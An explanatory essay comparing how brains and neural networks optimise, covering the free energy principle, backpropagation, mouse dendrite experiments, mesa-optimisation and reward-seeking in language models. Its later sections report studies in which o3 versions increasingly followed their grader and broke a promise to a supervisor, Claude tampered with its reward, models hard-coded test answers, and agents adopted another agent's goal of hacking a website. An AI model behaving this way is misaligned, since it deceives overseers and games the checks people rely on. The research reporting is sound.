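Suppose a listener hears a rustle in a hedge. Before the noise, the chance that a cat was there was 0.2. A cat would cause a rustle with probability 0.9, and the wind alone would cause one with probability 0.1. The total probability of a rustle is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26, so the surprise is 1.35. If the listener thinks a cat and the wind are equally likely causes, the free energy is 1.43. Raising the probability of a cat to 0.69, the answer Bayes' rule gives, lowers the free energy to 1.35 and makes the listener's belief more accurate.

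The principle is harder to apply to action, because someone who wanted only to avoid surprise could sit in a dark, silent room. Its defenders answer that people have a built-in expectation of being fed, warm and safe, so starving in a dark room would be very surprising. In their models, the utility of an outcome equals the logarithm of its expected probability. Gershman (2019), in *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?*, objects that a person born into poverty may well expect to go without basic goods, yet does not want to. Gershman also points out that if theorists can choose the probabilities to match a person's utilities, the theory could be ordinary decision theory "in disguise". On this reading, the brain still has a utility function under another name, with a bonus for gaining information.

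Critics also object that no observation could count against the principle. *The myth of the Bayesian brain* presents an imaginary debate in which a critic complains that a theory covering everything from bacteria to candle flames explains little about brains. *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026) reports a related complaint that the principle's account of action may make predictions too similar to those of other theories to be falsifiable.

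Defenders of the free energy principle largely accept that the principle itself can't be falsified, but deny that this is a fault. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) compares it to the principle of least action in physics, which helps people calculate where a particular ball will go but doesn't tell them how to throw it. Researchers can still test whether the free energy principle applies to a given kind of system. *On Bayesian mechanics* acknowledges that early papers presented it as a theory of the brain, while later work has treated it more as a framework for building models. *The empire strikes back* (2021) goes further and argues that the principle is compatible with treating all scientific models as useful fictions.

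This is a fair defence of the mathematics, but if the principle describes anything that keeps itself in one piece, then saying that a brain minimises free energy is an as-if description, much like Werbos's comparison with physics. A claim about the brain's mechanism, which is what matters here, needs further assumptions. For example, one well-known model assumes that the brain represents causes in layers, simplifies its uncertainty in a particular way and corrects its beliefs step by step. As Gershman notes, these assumptions give the model testable predictions, and many experiments have supported it. But those experiments are evidence for the model with its added assumptions, and another model based on the same principle could make different predictions.

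### Whether a changing objective is still a utility function

Formally, an objective that changes can still be a utility function if the description of each outcome includes whatever makes the objective change. Water is worth a lot to a thirsty animal and nothing to one that has drunk enough, but both can rank bodily states the same way. If an animal has fixed set-points and doesn't discount the future, its rewards over a day add up to its distance from those set-points in the morning minus its distance from them at night. Maximising total reward therefore means finishing the day as close to the set-points as possible. An experimenter can test this by measuring how thirsty the animal is before offering it a drink.

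Gershman makes a similar point about goals that people make up. A theorist can rewrite the problem facing any agent that chooses its own goals as one with a fixed reward function, by treating the agent's current goals and expectations as part of its situation. But the agent may not be good at maximising that function. People who choose a goal and concentrate on it often persist too long when it turns out badly.

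Counting goals as part of the outcome also makes the utility function less informative. In March, Lena swaps a cookery book for some juggling balls, and in May she swaps them back. As with Ruth's lunches, a utility function can fit both choices if it counts the same item as a different outcome when her goals have changed. But to predict what she will do in June, an observer needs a rule for when her goals change. Gershman's formula is such a rule, and evidence could show that it is wrong. Without a rule, the observer could credit Lena with a new goal after every choice, and the utility function would fit any behaviour, as it does in Dewey's construction.

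Some decisions change what a person finds rewarding, as Gershman says of having a baby. If people simply wanted as much reward as possible, they would welcome any change that made reward easier to get. Byrnes would not mind ceasing to enjoy chocolate, but would vow to alter their own brain if that were the only way to keep finding it fulfilling to make the world better. Someone who thinks like this judges a future objective by their present one. A utility function might describe their choice, but it would have to rank the things they care about now rather than just add up the reward signals that will train their brain later.

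## How networks are trained, and whether brains learn that way

A reward shows that an action turned out well, but not which of the brain's connections helped to produce it. Engineers have the same problem with artificial networks, and they use calculus to work out which of millions or billions of weights to change, and in what direction. If brains solve the problem in a similar way, that would support the versions of the argument that compare how brains and networks learn.

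### Gradient descent

The simplest possible network has a single weight, $w$, and multiplies its input by that weight. Suppose $w$ is 1, the input $x$ is 2 and the target $y$, the answer the network ought to give, is 6. The network's output is 2. If the loss is the squared error, then

$$L = (wx - y)^2 = (2 - 6)^2 = 16$$

The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as the weight increases:

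$$\frac{dL}{dw} = 2x(wx - y) = 2 \times 2 \times (2 - 6) = -16$$

The gradient is negative, so increasing the weight will reduce the loss. Gradient descent subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from the weight. With a multiplier of 0.05, the new weight is $1 - 0.05 \times (-16) = 1.8$. The output rises to 3.6 and the loss falls to 5.76. A second step takes the weight to 2.28 and the loss to 2.07, and further steps bring the weight closer to 3, where the loss is 0.

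The gradient describes how the loss changes only close to the current weight. With a multiple of 0.3, the first step would have taken the weight to 5.8 and increased the loss to 31.36.

In a larger network, every weight has its own gradient. Changing each weight in the direction opposite to its gradient, and in proportion to it, reduces the loss more than any other small change of the same overall size. In practice, engineers estimate the gradients from a small batch of examples at a time, so a single step can make the network worse on the other examples.

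### Backpropagation

One way to find a gradient is by trial and error. *Towards an integration of deep learning and neuroscience* (Marblestone, Wayne and Kording, 2016) describes a method called "twiddle", which nudges one weight and checks whether the loss falls. In the example above, nudging the weight from 1 to 1.01 reduces the loss from 16 to about 15.84, which gives a gradient of roughly −16. But a network with a billion weights would need about a billion such tests for every step.

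Backpropagation finds all the gradients at once by working backwards from the error. Suppose a network has two weights in a row. It multiplies the input by $a$ to get the activity of a middle unit, then multiplies that by $b$ to get the output. If the input is 2, $a$ is 0.5 and $b$ is 2, the middle unit's activity is 1 and the output is 2. The target is 6, so the loss is again 16. The calculation then runs as follows:

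1. The gradient for the output is 2 × (2 − 6) = −8.
2. Increasing $b$ by a small amount increases the output by 1 times that amount, because the middle unit's activity is 1. The gradient for $b$ is −8 × 1 = −8.
3. Increasing the middle unit's activity increases the output by twice as much, because $b$ is 2. The gradient for the middle unit is −8 × 2 = −16.
4. Increasing $a$ increases the middle unit's activity by twice as much, because the input is 2. The gradient for $a$ is −16 × 2 = −32.

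This is the chain rule from calculus. The calculation for each layer reuses the result from the layer after it, so finding every gradient takes only a few times as much computation as running the network once. If the engineer changes each weight by 0.01 times its gradient, $a$ becomes 0.82, $b$ becomes 2.08 and the loss falls to 6.70.

### Training a language model

A language model first learns to predict text. Given "The cat sat on the", it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The loss is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave the token that actually came next. If that token is "mat" and $p$ is 0.2, the loss is 1.61. If training raises $p$ to 0.5, the loss falls to 0.69. Surprise in the free-energy principle has the same formula. Developers repeat the process over trillions of tokens, using backpropagation to find the gradients.

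Developers then use reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, and they score them with an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests, or with a second network that predicts which answers people would prefer. In one common method, the model answers the same question several times, and training makes the answers that scored above average more likely. Suppose one of four answers is right and scores 1, while the others score 0. The average is 0.25, so training raises the probability of the right answer with a strength of 0.75 and lowers the probability of each wrong answer with a strength of 0.25.

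When people say that a neural network optimises an objective, they are therefore describing several stages of training, each with its own objective. Whether the finished model pursues any of these objectives is a separate question. At every stage, backpropagation calculates a separate change for each weight, even in reinforcement learning, where the whole answer receives only one score. Dopamine resembles that score because it reaches many neurons at once, but this does not show whether the brain also has something like backpropagation.

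### The proposal that brains optimise too

Marblestone, Wayne and Kording proposed in 2016 that the brain has many cost functions, an idea Asterisk later described. They meant that neurons in a brain area can change their properties, such as the strength of their connections, to get better at whatever the area's cost function measures. Because physical processes can also be described as optimising a cost function, the three researchers claimed more specifically that the brain has two kinds of mechanism. One adjusts each neuron according to its contribution to an overall result, and the other determines which cost functions the brain's networks learn from.

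On this view, an area's cost function can also change as a person grows up. An area that recognises faces might begin with a crude innate test, such as whether there are two dots above a line, and later learn to distinguish expressions using signals from areas that deal with social rewards. Marblestone and colleagues also expected much of the brain's ability to come from its built-in structure, with some circuits needing little learning.

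They accepted that some learning needs no general method of optimisation. In Hebbian learning, for example, the connection between two neurons changes according to how closely their activity is correlated. But they argued that simple local rules like this can't account for how well brains learn. They also pointed out that people's movements are sometimes close to optimal, for instance in using little energy. That is weak evidence about learning, because efficient circuits could have evolved, or people could improve their movements by trial and error.

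In 2019, Blake Richards and colleagues proposed that neuroscientists study the brain in terms of the three things engineers specify when they design a network: its objective functions, its learning rules and its architecture (how its units connect). The objective may be the hardest of these to identify. In *How learning unfolds in the brain*, Hennig, Oby and colleagues (2021) compare training a network to name animals in pictures with teaching a child to do the same. The engineer chooses what the network's training minimises, but a teacher who wants the child to give the right names can't ensure that this goal drives the changes in the child's brain.

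"The brain learns by optimising" can refer to at least three different findings. Suppose performance on a task rises by 4 for each extra unit of activity in neuron A and falls by 1 for each extra unit in neuron B.

- **Learning improves performance.** The brain might change both neurons at random and keep the changes that bring more reward.
- **Learning uses tailored error signals.** A gets a signal that pushes its activity up, and B gets one that pushes its activity down. If each changes by one unit, performance rises by 5.
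- **Learning follows the gradient of one objective.** A's activity rises four times as much as B's falls. A change of the same overall size then improves performance by about 5.8, the most possible.

Evidence for one of these findings often doesn't support the others. Tailored signals can improve performance without following the gradient, as when A and B change by equal amounts. A brain could also follow the gradient without tailored signals. If A and B vary randomly, independently and to the same degree, and the brain weights each variation by how well it turned out, the average changes in A and B will be in the ratio 4 to −1. But with millions of neurons, this would take very many attempts.

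### Objections to backpropagation in the brain

Neuroscientists have long doubted that brains could use backpropagation. In the example with two weights, finding the gradient for $a$ required the value of $b$. A computer can look up $b$, but in a brain $b$ would be the strength of a synapse, a junction where one neuron passes signals to another, normally in only one direction. To carry errors backwards, the brain would need a second set of connections whose strengths kept matching those of the forward connections during learning.

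The match need not be exact. If the backward connection had a strength of 1.5 instead of 2, the brain would calculate a gradient of −24 for $a$ instead of −32, and $a$ would still change in the right direction. But with a strength of −1, $a$ would change in the wrong direction.

Timing is another problem. A computer runs the network forwards, stops, and then sends the errors back. The brain receives new information constantly, so errors would have to travel alongside ordinary signals without mixing with them. Errors can also be negative, whereas a neuron can't fire fewer than zero times a second. Some theories assign a separate error neuron to every ordinary neuron, but such exact pairing seems biologically unlikely.

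Many theorists have tried to design circuits that avoid these problems. *'Backpropagation and the brain' realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* (Max, Jaras and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent attempt, a model with two populations of neurons in each area of the cortex. Representation neurons carry information about the task, while error neurons carry errors between areas through their own connections. The two populations need not match one to one, and the model learns continuously, without stopping to send errors back. The researchers based the connections between areas on measurements from the visual cortex of macaques.

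In the model, two voltages pull on each representation neuron. One comes from representation neurons in other areas and the other from nearby error neurons. Ignoring leakage, the neuron settles at

$$u = \frac{g_{\text{rep}}\,u_{\text{pred}} + g_{\text{err}}\,u_{\text{err}}}{g_{\text{rep}} + g_{\text{err}}}$$

where $u_{\text{pred}}$ and $u_{\text{err}}$ are the two voltages, and $g_{\text{rep}}$ and $g_{\text{err}}$ set how strongly each one pulls. Suppose the voltages are 10 and 20, and the pulls are 9 and 1. The neuron settles at 11, so the error has moved it by 1 from where the other inputs alone would have put it. Each incoming connection then changes in proportion to a voltage difference like this one and to the activity of the neuron that sends the signal. Both quantities are available at the synapse. As the pull of the errors becomes very weak compared with that of the other inputs,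 the model can reproduce a network that learns by backpropagation.

Max and colleagues report that the model learned a wide range of tasks and worked with many areas, while rival models that calculate errors inside dendrites (the branches on which neurons receive signals) did not scale beyond two areas. This weakens the claim that backpropagation is impossible in a brain, but it doesn't show that the brain uses it, since researchers can build several circuits that approximate it. Max and colleagues support their design by citing neurons in mice, monkeys and other animals that respond to mismatches between what the animal expected and what happened, but such neurons would also be useful to a brain that learned in some other way.

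### Tailored signals in mice

To test whether neurons get tailored error signals, a researcher has to know what signal each neuron should get, which is usually impossible. Valerio Francioni, a neuroscientist who worked on the problem at MIT, gives the example of someone learning the piano. A researcher could record changes in the person's brain but wouldn't know which neurons to make more active to improve the person's playing (reported by MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences).

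Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, solved this by assigning the neurons' roles in the task themselves. *Nature* published the study in February 2026. The researchers chose eight or ten neurons in each mouse's retrosplenial cortex, an area towards the back of the brain, and divided them at random into two equal groups. A computer monitored the neurons through a microscope. Activity in the "plus" neurons rotated a striped pattern on a screen towards horizontal, and activity in the "minus" neurons rotated it towards vertical. A mouse that got the pattern to horizontal within 28 seconds received a drop of sugar water.

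On the first day, the researchers set the target so that each mouse's ordinary brain activity would reach it about half the time. All six mice learned the task, and from about the ninth day they succeeded in more than 75% of trials on average. Their plus neurons stayed about as active as before, while the minus neurons became less active. The two groups were mixed in the same patch of cortex and had been equally active at the start, so the mice couldn't have learned the task by making the whole area more or less active.

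Francioni and colleagues looked for teaching signals in the dendrites. These neurons have a long dendrite that reaches towards the surface of the brain, where feedback from other areas tends to arrive. The far part of the dendrite is usually active at the same time as the cell body, but the relative strength of their activity varies. The researchers worked out the usual dendritic response for a given cell-body response, then measured how far each actual dendritic response was above or below it. If the usual response was 10 and the actual response was 12, for example, the difference was +2.

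This difference changed in opposite ways in the two groups. As the pattern got closer to horizontal, the dendrites of plus neurons responded relatively strongly and those of minus neurons relatively weakly, and this reversed as the pattern moved away. If the brain sent every neuron the same error signal, both groups should have changed in the same way. All six mice showed the effect, and it remained when the researchers compared periods in which the cell bodies were equally active.

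The signals also contained a little information about success. From the differences across all the recorded neurons, a computer could identify with 63% accuracy whether a mouse had just succeeded or failed, and predict with 57% accuracy whether it was about to succeed or fail. Guessing would be 50% accurate.

In other mice, the researchers used light to activate cells in the outermost layer of the cortex that inhibit the neurons' far dendrites. The opposite signals disappeared, and the mice failed to learn the task. The light also made the neurons active less often, which could have made the target harder to reach, but the researchers allowed for this by setting the target with the light on. The inhibition may still have interfered with something else the mice needed, such as processing the picture on the screen.

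This is strong evidence that signals in the cortex can differ between neurons according to each neuron's role in a task, but weaker evidence that those signals guide learning. Francioni and colleagues acknowledge that some of the dendritic activity may help the mouse control the pattern at that moment, rather than change the strength of its synapses.

The experiment also doesn't show that mice use backpropagation. The signals followed changes in the error, whereas standard backpropagation sends back the error itself. Suppose the pattern is 60 degrees from the target and getting closer in one case, and 15 degrees away and moving further off in another. The mouse's plus neurons would get the more favourable signal in the first case, even though the error is larger. Francioni and colleagues think their results could also fit target propagation, a method in which each neuron receives a target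 for its own activity instead of a gradient.

Some neurons had no direct effect on the pattern, but their activity rose and fell with that of the plus or minus neurons, and their dendrites showed the same opposite signals. This result is difficult to interpret. If these neurons had no influence at all, their gradients would be zero, so the brain would be assigning credit by correlation. But they may have influenced the pattern indirectly, through their connections to the neurons that controlled it.

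Finally, the researchers supplied the objective. The mice learned to turn a pattern because this earned them sugar water, so the experiment can't show whether the brain has one objective or many when it learns outside the laboratory.

### Changes that are hard to explain as optimisation

Hennig and colleagues describe features of learning in the brain that fit less well with how networks learn. Much of their evidence comes from monkeys that moved a cursor on a screen using the activity of about 90 neurons or small groups of neurons in the motor cortex. Once a monkey could do this well, the researchers changed how the activity moved the cursor, so the monkey had to learn again.

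Within a day, monkeys learned the new rule much more easily if it suited how their neurons already varied together. If two neurons always rose and fell by the same amount, for example, a monkey could easily control a cursor that responded to the sum of their activity, but couldn't move one that responded to the difference. Training can usually change any of an artificial network's weights, so engineers would expect it to break up a pattern like this if doing so reduced the loss. The monkeys' patterns hardly changed in a day, even when the patterns limited performance, but monkeys did develop new ones with weeks of practice.

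This also affects the direction of learning. Suppose the brain estimates the gradient from its own random variation, and B's activity has four times the variance of A's. Performance still rises by 4 for each unit of A and falls by 1 for each unit of B. Weighting each variation by its result now changes A and B in an average ratio of 4 to −4, because B's higher variance makes its average change four times as large. Raising A by one unit and lowering B by one unit improves performance by 5, whereas a step of the same length along the gradient would improve it by 5.8. The brain could correct for this only if it took account of how much each neuron varies.

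Hennig and colleagues also find that the brain uses several learning processes at once, even for simple tasks. When someone reaches for a cup, one process seems to correct the direction of the hand, while another responds only to whether the person grasped it. In monkeys, changes over a few hours seemed to reduce errors in the cursor's direction, while changes over weeks seemed to increase the rate of reward. *Identifying cortical learning algorithms using brain machine interfaces* (2025) also concludes that monkeys combine several learning methods, but the methods it modelled don't explain all the changes in neural activity.

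If each process has its own objective, the combined changes may not follow the gradient of any single objective. This is also true of some artificial networks. In a generative adversarial network, one part learns to make fake pictures while another learns to detect them, and an improvement in one can make the other's task harder. So even if brains lack a single, fixed objective, that does not distinguish them from all artificial networks.

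The remaining feature is that much of the change in neural activity during learning is unrelated to the task. Neural activity drifts over time and varies with alertness, hunger and tiredness. In one experiment, pausing the task or changing the rule caused large shifts in activity in the monkeys' motor cortex, which altered the cursor's speed and direction. Such shifts can make up most of the change in activity during learning, and some make performance worse. By contrast, when a network learns by gradient descent, the gradient determines how its activity changes.

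This is good evidence that researchers can't read a brain's objective directly from changes in its activity. It is weaker evidence against gradient-based learning, because activity can change without any change in the synapses. A tired monkey's neurons may fire differently even if the monkey has learned nothing, just as a network's activity changes when it receives a different input. *Three-factor gradient-ascent approximation explains local-circuit plasticity during BCI learning* (2025) uses experiments that tracked connections as well as activity, and argues that an approximation to gradient ascent accounts for how the connections changed.

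Some of the differences may also reflect what the networks were built to do. Aaron Batista, one of the Pittsburgh researchers, said that an artificial system usually does one thing very well, while many processes happen in the brain at the same time (reported in Vaccar, *Does the brain learn in the same way that machines learn?*). His description of artificial systems is less true of language models, which can do many tasks, although their developers still train them on a few explicit objectives.

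Hennig and colleagues still call optimisation a promising starting point, and suggest that changes unrelated to a task might serve other objectives, such as preserving memories. This is possible, but as with Lena's changing goals, the idea is testable only if theorists say beforehand which objectives they expect.

### What matching a trained network shows

A brain may have learned differently from a network even when the changes in the two match. Sörensen, DiCarlo and Kar (2026), in *Hierarchical optimization predicts plasticity in the macaque inferior temporal cortex*, trained three monkeys to recognise eight objects against varied backgrounds. They recorded from the inferior temporal cortex, an area involved in recognising objects, in these monkeys and in three that had not learned the task. In the trained monkeys, the typical recording site was 63% more selective between objects, and it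 was easier to tell from the recordings which object a monkey was looking at.

The researchers then used gradient descent to train 660 artificial networks on the same pictures. Of these, 208 performed about as well as the monkeys, and 59 of the 208 also matched the size of the changes in the monkeys' brains on all three measures. Those 59 also best predicted changes that the training had not aimed at, such as how accurately an object's size could be read from the recordings.

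This supports the idea that learning adjusts the visual system to improve performance. But most networks that matched the monkeys' performance did not match their brains on every measure, so sharing an objective and a learning method did not guarantee similar changes. The three training methods the researchers compared all used gradient descent, so the study can't show whether another method would have done as well. Sörensen and colleagues treat gradient descent as a way of calculating how a system should change, and allow that the brain may use a different mechanism.

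Some ways of learning also improve performance more than taking the steepest small step each time. *Gradient Descent as Loss Landscape Navigation* (2025) points out that a learner could plan a whole sequence of changes instead of only the next one, and could account for how its adjustable quantities relate to one another. A brain that departed from the plain gradient might therefore still be learning well.

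Which step is steepest also depends on how one measures the size of a change. In the earlier example, equal changes to A and B improved performance less than the best change of the same size. But if a theorist measures each neuron's change relative to how much that neuron normally varies, equal changes become the steepest. Any small change that improves performance is the steepest by some measure of size. As with Dewey's utility function, a theorist who chooses the measure after seeing such a change can always make it fit. Unless the theorist specifies both the objective and the measure in advance, the claim that a brain follows a gradient means only that its learning improves performance.

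## What trained networks themselves pursue

Once training ends, a network's weights stay fixed and nothing needs to calculate the loss. When a language model continues "The cat sat on the" for a user, there is no correct token to compare its probabilities with. Saying that a network optimises its loss therefore describes how developers trained it, but doesn't necessarily describe what the finished network does.

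The single-weight network from the previous section shows how the two can differ. Its input was 2, its target was 6, and training moved its weight towards 3. Suppose the engineer actually wanted a network that adds 4 to any number. The right answer for an input of 2 is still 6, so a weight of 3 gives a loss of 0. But if the input is 5, the network outputs 15 instead of 9. It multiplies by 3 because that gave the right answer in training, and it isn't trying to reduce its error on the new input.

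### Learned optimisers

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score highly on an objective it explicitly represents. A satnav that compares routes by journey time meets this definition. So does gradient descent, which searches through possible weights. Developers optimise a picture-labelling network to make few errors, but the network itself usually isn't an optimiser, because it only turns pixels into a label.

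If a task calls for planning, gradient descent might still find weights that make the network search, by predicting the results of several plans and picking the best one. Hubinger and colleagues call this kind of learned optimiser a mesa-optimiser. Engineers choose the training objective but not the objective the network learns, which only has to produce good results during training.

Their example is an agent that learns to navigate mazes in which every door is red, with a reward of 1 for reaching a door. An agent that looks for doors and an agent that looks for red things would earn exactly the same rewards, so the rewards don't favour either one. In a maze with blue doors and other objects that are red, the agent that looks for red things would skilfully navigate to those objects instead of the doors.

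Hubinger and colleagues compare this with evolution, which roughly selects organisms for how well they pass on their genes. Most organisms, such as plants, only carry out responses that worked for their ancestors. Human brains, on this account, also search for ways to achieve goals, so people can do things that are entirely new to evolution, such as building computers. But people pursue goals other than the one evolution selected for. Few care how common their genes are, and some decide not to have children.

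Hubinger and colleagues describe the comparison between evolution and network training as only an "evocative analogy" and do not expect it to survive close scrutiny. It does show that selecting for something doesn't guarantee a system that wants it. But it is a poor guide to how often this mismatch occurs in machine learning, because evolution changes genes, which shape a person's thoughts only indirectly, whereas gradient descent directly adjusts the weights that produce a network's behaviour.

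### Whether people fit the definition

Matthew Barnett objected on an online forum that humans, the standard example of learned optimisers, don't meet the definition, because presumably no part of the brain explicitly stores an objective for the rest to maximise. He also thinks a person making a decision usually considers three or four options at most, so the decision depends mostly on the habits and rules of thumb that determine which options come to mind.

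Barnett's other example is a small network that collects keys in a maze. It could be following a simple rule, going towards a key if one is in sight and otherwise following the wall, though an observer might think that it searches for the route that yields the most keys. If its developers had rewarded it for opening chests, and keys were only useful for that, it would have learned the wrong goal without searching for anything.

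One reply was that people who carefully plan a complicated attack must be searching through plans. Another was that the brain could store its objective in the strengths of its connections. Barnett answered that such an objective would not be explicit, because nobody could easily extract it, and predicted that extracting a consistent objective from a human brain would be very hard. The recordings from monkeys suggest that a brain can represent the value of juice fairly explicitly, but that is much narrower than a single objective for everything the animal does.

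A co-author of the 2019 paper largely accepted the objection, and was willing to give up the claim that capable systems are optimisers in the strict sense, but not the claim that their goals can differ from the objective that shaped them. This is a reasonable retreat, since the evolution comparison supports the weaker claim. It also removes one defence of the argument about brains and networks. If neither people nor networks generally search for options that score highly on a stored objective, such a search can't be what makes them alike.

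### Whether reward becomes the goal

In reinforcement learning, it is tempting to assume that the trained system wants reward. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued against this in 2022, focusing on methods that learn a policy directly. The simplest of these changes the weights $\theta$ after each action by

$$\Delta\theta = \eta\, R\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

where $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the network gives to action $a$ in situation $s$, $R$ is the reward and $\eta$ is a small constant. The last part of the formula is the direction in which to change the weights to make the action more likely, and the reward determines how far they move. The network itself calculates only $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, which doesn't contain $R$.

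Turner imagines a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the calculations that led to that result, such as recognising rubbish and grabbing it. If the robot later learns that the button causes these changes, it still has no obvious reason to want to press it, because it has never been rewarded for acting on thoughts about the button. Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers reward without completing its task to completing the task without reward. Turner did not expect ordinary training to produce one.

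Training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, but this doesn't mean that a trained agent must want reward. Turner argues that training selects just as strongly for anything that always comes with reward, such as reaching a door or putting rubbish in a bin. His argument leaves open which of these things the agent will want.

Theorems also show that some learning methods eventually find the policy that earns the most reward. Turner points out that these theorems assume far more exploration than a real agent could survive. An agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself.

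Turner partly revised this view in 2025. The robot in the example learned about the button late, but a language model has already read about reward before reinforcement learning begins. Training can therefore strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. Turner now considers reward optimisers more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce a system that reliably tries to influence the reward signal. In one experiment, Anthropic gradually encouraged its Claude model to tamper with its own reward function, but the model did so in only 8 of about 33,000 trials. Models much more often find unintended ways to score well, such as writing the expected answers to a test into a program. Turner counts this as exploiting a badly specified task, because a model can do it without pursuing the reward signal.

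### A model that increasingly followed its grader

Turner's argument could be read more generally to mean that reinforcement learning doesn't lead a system to act on what earns reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) provide evidence against this broader claim. They studied whether models follow their grader, the automated process that scores their answers. This is hard to measure because a model that does what its developers want behaves the same as one that does whatever the grader rewards, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

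The researchers therefore changed what the models had learned about the grader. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one reinforcement learning run, before any safety training, and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on thousands of invented articles, memos and manuals in which the grader preferred one style of computer code and users preferred another. The documents for the other copy reversed these preferences. All the documents described only these preferences, so that the models couldn't imitate other AI systems that obeyed a grader.

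The researchers then gave both copies coding tasks and calculated

$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(\text{grader prefers } f) - \text{rate}_f(\text{grader prefers the alternative})$$

where $\text{rate}_f$ is how often the code has feature $f$. If the copies used the feature in 70% and 30% of their answers, the gap would be 40 percentage points. A model that followed users instead would have a negative gap. The documents had to describe both sides' preferences, because in early trials with only one side, models inferred that everyone else wanted the same thing.

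Højmark and colleagues compared how much o3 followed the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions of o3 followed the grader more. The gaps between the others, such as between users and the leadership, changed comparatively little, so the model had become more responsive to the grader in particular.

Another experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but couldn't complete its task without it. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded completing tasks while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences.

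| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

For the late version, the odds of breaking the promise were about 68 times as high under the first set of documents as under the second, compared with about twice as high for the early version. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by the same researchers, reports a similar pattern in a test where the model faced penalties unless it falsified reports for a regulator.

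To check their method, they trained three versions of another model: one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had learned to please. They also tested a version of the same model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on tests. Its grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original.

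This is strong evidence that what o3 had learned about its grader influenced what it did, and that this influence grew during the run. But the evidence comes from one run without safety training, and the size of the trend varied between tests. The documents may also have had side effects. Both sets made the early version break its promise less often than before, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty.

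The experiment can't show whether the model valued the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, so Turner's narrower prediction, about systems that try to influence the reward signal, could still be right. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that altering how its Claude Fable 5 model represented graders changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. This evidence from inside a network supports a mechanistic claim more directly than behaviour alone could.

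A language model can also take on goals from the text it receives. Levine gives the example of an attack on the Hugging Face website in July 2026, in which hundreds of AI agents adopted another AI agent's goal of hacking the site. No human had given them that goal. A description of what a model pursues may therefore have to include its instructions as well as its training.

### Fitting utility functions to language models

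Researchers can also test a language model as they would test a person, by asking it to choose. In 2025, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes and fitted utility functions to the answers. According to *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026), the team used 510 outcomes in 30 categories and concluded that the models' preferences were stable and transitive, and that larger models' preferences were more coherent.

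The method allows for some inconsistency by treating the utility of each outcome as varying from one choice to the next. Outcome $i$ has an average utility $\mu_i$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_i$, and the probability of choosing it over outcome $j$ is

$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_i - \mu_j}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2 + \sigma_j^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ turns the result into a probability using the normal distribution. If two outcomes have average utilities of 2 and 1, and both standard deviations are 0.5, the model should choose the first about 92% of the time. Researchers fit these numbers to some of the choices and then check whether they predict the rest.

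The developers had not intended some of the resulting rankings. For example, models valued the lives of people of some nationalities above those of others. Such rankings would be a serious safety problem if they guided what models do elsewhere.

### Offering a model what it prefers

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utility functions to the choices of seven language models among four kinds of outcome: saving people of different religions, saving people of different nationalities, saving animals and adopting political policies. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices not used in the fitting, and at least 88.9% for every model and kind of outcome.

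They then asked each model to write essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. The instructions presented every task as a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model won. In one version, the outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking, and in the other it came from the bottom third. Three other language models judged which version's work was better, without knowing what the sponsor had offered. Zhou and Ackerman collected 8,400 such comparisons.

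Work done for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the non-tied comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement. Larger differences in utility didn't help, nor did letting the models reason before writing essays.

The models could do better work when something else in the instructions changed:

| Comparison | Share won by the first version |
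|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against dispreferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Appeal for effort against no appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator against a "skilled" one | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The appeal for effort stressed how important the competition was and how well the model needed to perform. It made the failure reports about 66 words longer on average and more specific about what should happen next. The judges could evidently detect better work, and the models weren't already doing their best. The result for preferred outcomes still has several possible explanations. A model might not take a sponsor's promise in a prompt seriously, or its training might have taught it to work equally well for anyone who asks. A conscientious translator with strong political views might do equally good work for clients they like and dislike.

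Zhou and Ackerman also tested harmful outcomes that developers had probably trained models to avoid, and the models did worse work when success would bring those outcomes about. A system that disliked the outcomes would do the same. The study therefore shows that the fitted utilities failed to predict the quality of the work, but not that outcomes never affect it. The utilities describe what the models choose when asked to choose, and using them to explain other behaviour would require further evidence. Zhou and Ackerman also acknowledge that newer or more capable models might behave differently.

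### Changing the options by degrees

Ajayi and colleagues doubted that the preferences were so coherent even within the choice test. They took outcomes from the 2025 study and wrote weaker and stronger versions of each to form a seven-step ladder. A ladder about a river might run from a few hardy fish surviving in it to people being able to drink from it. They kept 100 ladders after checking them with another language model and human reviewers.

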